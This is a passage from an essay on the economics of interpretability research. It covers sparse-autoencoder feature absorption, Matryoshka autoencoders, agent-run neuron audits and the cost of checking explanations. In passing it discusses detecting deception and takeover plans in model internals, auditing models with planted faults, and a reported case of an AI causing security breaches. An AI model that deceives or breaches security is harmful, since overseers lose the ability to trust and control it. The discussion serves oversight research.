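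The researchers found the reason by looking at individual mistakes. In one autoencoder, a latent that responded to the word "short" had absorbed part of the role of a latent that fired on words beginning with S. The S latent stayed off for "short", and the "short" latent fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe's as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt activation. Removing it made the model much less confident that the word began with S, but had no significant effect if the researchers first deleted the S component from its direction.

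Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose that a general feature is present in 25 per cent of activations, and that in a fifth of those cases (5 per cent of the total) a more specific feature is present too. Both have a strength of 1. If each has its own latent and both latents fire when they should, the average total strength is:

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

Now suppose that the specific latent's direction includes the general feature, and the general latent switches off whenever the specific one is on. The average falls to:

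0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

The autoencoder rebuilds every activation perfectly in both cases, but the sparsity penalty is smaller in the second. Chanin and colleagues proved this for pairs of features and confirmed it by training a four-latent autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies. Autoencoders that limit the number of active latents also absorb features, because absorption frees a latent for something else.

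Absorption can mislead someone who relies on a latent to detect dangerous behaviour. A latent that seems to represent deception might not fire on one kind of deception, and the examples where it does fire would not reveal the gap.

The team found absorption in every autoencoder it tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. It concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not solve the problem. A laboratory that paid for a larger run of the same kind would have ended up with an autoencoder with more gaps in its general latents.

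### How a new training method reduced it

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed what the autoencoder has to do during training. Their design is named after Russian nesting dolls. It has 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 must also be able to rebuild the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The main part of the loss is the sum of the five errors:

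loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of latents and x̂₅ uses all of them. Suppose that the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. The smallest group has to rebuild the activation for "short" without the "short" latent, so the S latent has to fire. General latents tend to end up in the early groups, and later ones can specialize without taking over their work.

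On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the new design did much better than BatchTopK, a standard design, on the first-letter test and slightly worse on reconstruction.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to represent each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Matryoshka autoencoders were also better at isolating an unwanted association, such as the link between gender and profession, for removal. *SynthSAEBench* also found, on artificial data, that Matryoshka had the best latents despite poor reconstruction.

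Bussmann and colleagues then trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the new design improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. This is the strongest reason to pay for methods before scale, because with a better method, additional latents can improve a dictionary instead of adding faults. Bussmann and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts.

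### What the discovery cost

Neither group published a full account of its computing time. The estimates below use the formula from the section on training costs, a speed of 150 trillion FLOP per second and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Step | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding absorption in Gemma Scope autoencoders | Training paid for by Google | About $230,000 for the whole collection (estimate) |
| Confirming it in autoencoders for two other small models | 500 million tokens each, hours not reported | A few dollars each (estimate) |
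| Training the five main Matryoshka autoencoders | About 13 GPU-hours (estimate) | $25 |
| Training all autoencoders for *C²R*, a later method | 300 GPU-hours | $600 |

The Matryoshka estimate includes the 50 per cent extra training time that the nested groups require. It leaves out the cost of collecting activations, comparing versions of the design and any failed attempts. Even if those multiplied the cost by ten, the total would be only $250.

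Even when experiments are cheap, research can be expensive because people cost far more. The absorption paper has six authors and the Matryoshka paper has four. If each author had worked for three months at $300,000 a year, the two projects would have cost $750,000 in labour, close to the price of the large run. Some of these people were in a research training programme and probably cost much less.

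The example was also chosen with hindsight. Researchers have tried many other ideas for improving autoencoders, and those that failed are harder to find in the literature. A funder would have to count the unsuccessful ones too to know what an average researcher-year produces.

The discovery also depended on Google's investment in Gemma Scope. Without that collection, Chanin's group could still have found the fault in a few autoencoders of its own, but it would have had much less evidence that adjusting size and sparsity couldn't remove it.

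### What small experiments can miss

Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka on a small model that plays chess, a common test because researchers know exactly what is on the board. Matryoshka did about as well as the other designs with few active latents and somewhat worse with many. A lab that ran only this test would have abandoned one of the more useful improvements of recent years. They suggest that the model's activations, with 512 dimensions, may have been too small for the larger numbers of active latents.

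Scale also affected the results on Gemma, where differences between versions of the design were clearer with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. An idea could just as easily look good in small tests and then stop working on larger models. Researchers therefore need enough money to repeat promising tests at a larger scale, which is why the budget above includes one-layer runs on Kimi K2 and a $50,000 pilot.

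Other questions can't be studied on a small model. According to Goodfire, large models encode more concepts and finer distinctions, so training a useful autoencoder on one may take billions of tokens, while tens of millions are enough for a smaller model. Goodfire also used its autoencoder to change how Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned while working on a coding problem. A researcher limited to models that don't write out their reasoning couldn't study this, however much time they had.

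Access to a large model isn't much use without software that can run it quickly. Recording activations for 3 billion tokens would take almost a year at 100 tokens per second, the speed Goodfire gives as an example of a naive setup. Two researchers with that setup would spend most of their contract waiting or writing infrastructure. They should first pay for an engineer's time, or for a place at an organisation that already has the software. People outside the companies that make Claude and GPT also can't record those models' activations at any price.

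Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, which is 1 or less because people working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work. If λ were 0.5, doubling the research effort would speed up progress by only 41 per cent. Research effort in their formula includes both researchers and compute, so the penalty also reduces the gain from more chips and doesn't by itself favour spending on compute. But a funder should expect the hundredth researcher on autoencoders to contribute less than the tenth. Hiring people to work on different methods should reduce the duplication.

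### How companies and funders have divided their money

OpenAI's figures for 2024 suggest that a leading AI company spends comparable amounts on research compute and on people. If the $700 million staff figure covered salaries alone, and salary was 40 per cent of total pay as Whitfill and Wu assume, then staff cost $1.75 billion, more than research compute. These figures cover the whole company, so they are weak evidence about spending on its interpretability team.

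Goodfire is a better guide to interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and, according to its February 2026 announcement on PR Newswire, another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Together, the two rounds would pay for 200 of McGrath's million-dollar runs. Their size doesn't show how Goodfire spends the money, but the work it has described in public is labour-intensive. Its account of the Kimi K2 project describes a great deal of engineering and less than $1,000 of GPU time for collecting activations, and it ends by inviting applications for research and infrastructure jobs. This is weak evidence, since a company may not write about its largest runs.

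A stronger sign that compute isn't the scarce resource is that OpenAI, which has plenty of it, considered buying the interpretability startup Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI considered the purchase after its own AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. OpenAI could have spent the same money on larger interpretability runs, but it was willing to consider paying for Goodfire's team, methods and software. The talks may also have reflected the urgency of the breaches or competition with Anthropic, a Goodfire investor, so the price isn't a clean measure of what researchers are worth.

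Small grants and training programmes paid for much of the work on absorption done outside the companies. Chanin and colleagues did theirs at LASR Labs, a research programme, and Bussmann and colleagues had funding from Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support.

Funders can still spend too little on compute. Chanin and colleagues wrote that "compute constraints" had limited how many autoencoders of other designs they could train, although each probably cost only a few dollars. An extra $1,000, a tiny fraction of what the researchers' time was worth, would have paid for hundreds of them.

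## What changes when AI agents do the research?

With AI agents, a laboratory can spend its compute money on language models that label neurons and latents, test explanations and propose experiments, instead of on one large training run. Spending on compute and spending on people then overlap, because some of the compute does work that people would otherwise do. In October 2026, a researcher using such tools argued that neurons are far more readable than the field had believed. The main obstacle is checking the explanations, because a language model can write a plausible one for about a cent, but ten minutes of a researcher's time to check it costs more than 2,000 times as much.

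### Buying labour with compute

Agents could use the $320,000 that the two researchers in the earlier million-dollar budget left unspent because they ran out of time. The Cognitive Revolution advertised its 2026 interview with Balsam as partly about "a $1000/Month ML Research Agent". At that price, $320,000 would pay for 26 agents for a year. Their compute would count as labour in the formula for research effort.

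If each agent reported one finding a week for 46 weeks, the laboratory would have about 1,200 findings, at $260 each. Suppose checking a finding takes a researcher a day, about as long as OpenAI's team needed to study one circuit in its sparse models. For a researcher who costs $300,000 a year, that day costs about $1,300, five times as much as the finding. The two researchers could check 460 findings in the year if they did nothing else.

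Spending on agents is easier to stop than spending on a large training run. A laboratory can pay for explanations of 100 neurons, look at them, and decide whether to buy more. The laboratory also benefits from training that someone else has paid for, since each new general-purpose model may be a better interpretability researcher than the last.

OpenAI was counting on AI to do interpretability research in 2023, when it published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The score measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. The method worked worse on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples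 and revised its explanations. More capable models also wrote better explanations, but people still wrote better ones than GPT-4.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata launched that project at OpenAI and had earlier co-written some of the best-known work on neurons in image models. On 15 October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

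Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He found more than a hundred other neurons in the model that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object.

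Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The two descriptions are compatible because a neuron can have a single explanation and still leave someone who sees it fire unsure whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

For language models, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think they were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, the concepts that share a neuron are unrelated. Cammarata doesn't rule out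 superposition, but he thinks it explains much less than he used to believe. He thinks bad tools, bad explanations and poorly trained networks account for much of the remaining disorder.

AI tools help partly because they can read text that most researchers can't. The blog thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", on web addresses written in base64, and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained more "pr" words and the translated Bengali fit the same pattern. A person might have given up on that neuron, but a current language model can decode and translate such text in seconds.

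These are the figures that drew the most attention:

| Target model | What the audit covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | Roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

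Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and will give the details in a later technical paper. He also expects the work to get easier. Larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. On this view, mapping a whole network may be easier than searching directly for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts.

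If he is right, the returns on compute would rise as more of the model was explained, whereas enlarging a sparse autoencoder brings diminishing gains. A laboratory could test this by measuring how much agent time each correct explanation takes when a tenth of a model's neurons have explanations, and again when half do.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different models, so the increase can't show how much the method improved. But the two GPT-2 XL figures are for the same network, and the sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance would move the 70 per cent figure by only about four points in either direction.

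The larger problem is that the 2023 project and the 2026 audits counted different things. In 2023, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activity well enough to pass a numerical threshold. (The 1.7 per cent comes to about 5,200 neurons, far more than the 1,000 or so that reached 0.8, so the threshold was presumably lower.) In 2026, a neuron passed if it had one main meaning, even if it also had minor related ones. Many neurons that failed the 2023 test might have passed the 2026 test if it had been used then.

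The unit counted is also different for Qwen3-32B. It is a pole, which is presumably either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. A neuron with unrelated functions on its two sides would then count as two successes, but an audit of whole neurons would count it as one failure.

thezvi agrees that the comparison isn't like for like and calls the work important but overstated. A fair comparison would be cheap, since OpenAI released its 2023 explanations and scoring code. Someone could have a current model explain Cammarata's 500 neurons, score the new explanations by the old method, and report how many pass.

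### What other researchers doubt

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

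His more serious objection is that understanding part of what each neuron does guarantees nothing about what neurons do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks. Nobody could rule this out by checking combinations one at a time. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so checking each pair for one cent would cost $470 million, and a plan could easily involve more than two neurons.

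Small errors also add up. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and each explanation has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12 per cent. Cammarata's crossword argument is a partial answer, because a wrong explanation should eventually clash with those around it. But he accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

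Others doubt that the essay changes much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right if they refer to different things, because knowing when a neuron fires is only the beginning of knowing how a model arrives at an answer.

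The most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside the specialty, several of them at OpenAI. One wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, were saying only that it was fine. Dean Ball was among the enthusiasts, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

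Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire. The claim may still be right, but this interest is a reason to wait for the technical paper and an independent replication.

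Some outside work already supports studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and used this to trace which neurons cause a given behaviour. Their result is about how many neurons a computation involves, not whether a person can say what each one means.

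Neurons are also only part of a language model. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the parts of each layer containing the neurons were already fairly tractable, but he expected researchers to need other tools for attention and for the activations that pass between layers. So researchers would still need the methods in the earlier sections even if they had a complete and correct list of neurons.

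### Does the essay count for ideas or for compute?

So far, interpretability research has been limited mostly by ideas. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he noticed the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He had looked at the same grid of images hundreds of times without asking what single thing they might have in common, and more compute wouldn't have led him to ask sooner.

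The audits did need compute, but probably very little. An agent that spent $1 on each of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons would cost $500, and one that spent $20 on each would cost $10,000. Cammarata worked on neurons for "many months". Six months of work by a researcher who costs $300,000 a year comes to $150,000, so his time was almost certainly the main expense.

The audits also didn't require an interpreter model, because the neurons are already part of the target model. This weakens the case for large training runs in particular. If neurons turn out to be good enough units of analysis, a laboratory can label them without training an interpreter model first.

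The compute would go to extending the audits from samples to whole models. Nearly all of Kimi K2 Thinking's trillion parameters belong to its neurons. Each neuron has about 21,500 parameters, so the model has about 47 million neurons, or 94 million poles. Describing every pole at one cent each would cost $940,000. That is nearly as much as the million-dollar run that McGrath doubted, and none of it would be spent on training.

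Cammarata would probably welcome it. He writes that in deep learning "the simple thing at absurd scale beats the clever one", and Ball expects frontier agents to do much of the work. But this argument for compute holds only if the descriptions are true, because anyone who relied on 94 million plausible but false descriptions would be worse off than with none.

### How well agents investigate models

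Agents do better at some interpretability tasks when they have information from inside the model they are studying. In one test, researchers trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on narrow material, such as documents containing false facts, and asked an agent to work out what the training had been about. The researchers measured how the training had changed each model's activations on the first few words of random text. Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training material, which the agent could read.

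Agents with this help identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model, and the specific details more than 30 times as well. The comparison takes almost no compute, but the gain may not carry over to ordinary models, since such narrow training could leave unusually obvious traces. The audits with natural language autoencoders gave agents a similar advantage on a model with a planted fault.

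In both cases, people had devised the method and the agent applied it. Proposing new methods is harder, and McGrath thought the field lacked them.

Agents could also become good at fixing bad behaviour without becoming good at interpretability. A team can test a fix by running the model and seeing whether the behaviour stops, and the fix may work even if no one learns what caused the problem. For example, an agent might change the training data so that a model stops flattering its users, without examining the model's internals. Interpretability has no equally simple test of success, so it is harder to train agents to do it or to tell when they have done it well.

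### What it costs to check an explanation

Language models are good at finding something the items in a list have in common, even when the connection is accidental. To show how an apparent jumble can have a hidden logic, Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which come from Italy. The example also shows a danger, because an agent that tries enough categories can find some logic in almost any jumble.

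A control would measure how often this happens. Researchers could mix passages from unrelated neurons, present each mixture as if it came from one neuron, and count how often the agent finds a single meaning. Let s be the true share of neurons with one main meaning and f the share of jumbled neurons that the agent wrongly passes. If the agent always recognizes the genuine cases:

reported share = s + (1 − s)·f

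| Wrongly passed (f) | True share if the agent reports 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |

An explanation is more convincing when it predicts new cases. The V-shape explanation predicts that the neuron fires for the corner of a pool table, which "cats and cars" would not suggest. Testing on new text is harder when the cases that matter are rare. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for latents, labels one latent from Qwen3-32B "creative and technical roles". A small language model wrote the label, and the page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. A use that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably be absent from that sample, so the label could be accurate for every passage in it and still miss the use that a safety team cares about.

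Labels have often looked less accurate on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant God, but that might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different results. Two unrelated AI systems labeling the same neurons would reveal some of these errors, but both could still give the same wrong answer.

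None of these checks shows how a neuron or latent affects the model's output. Testing that requires changing the neuron or latent and seeing what happens, and latents with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. OpenAI looked for latents behind an undesired behaviour by comparing two related models, only one of which had the behaviour. Testing every latent would have taken too much compute, so the team tested only those whose activations differed most between the models. But those latents need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the shortlist could leave out the most important ones. The team therefore turned to attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an output, to choose better candidates.

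Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. The first and third prices below are assumptions. The second is the price, at the GPU rate used earlier, of running the model on 100 passages of 128 tokens with one neuron switched off. This takes about six seconds of GPU time at the speed used earlier.

| Step | Cost per pole | 500 poles | All poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model writes a description | $0.01 | $5 | $33,000 |
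| Switch the neuron off and record the change in predicted words | $0.003 | $1.50 | $10,000 |
| Change the neuron, write longer answers and have an AI model grade them | $0.10 | $50 | $330,000 |
| A researcher spends ten minutes on the result | $27 | $14,000 | $89 million |

A well-funded laboratory could afford to run every automated step on the whole model, but not to pay people to spend even ten minutes on each pole. People would have to check a random sample and trust AI graders for the rest. If researchers checked 300 explanations, at a cost of about $8,000, and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred were wrong. That would still allow for up to 33,000 wrong explanations in the model, and researchers wouldn't know which ones they were.
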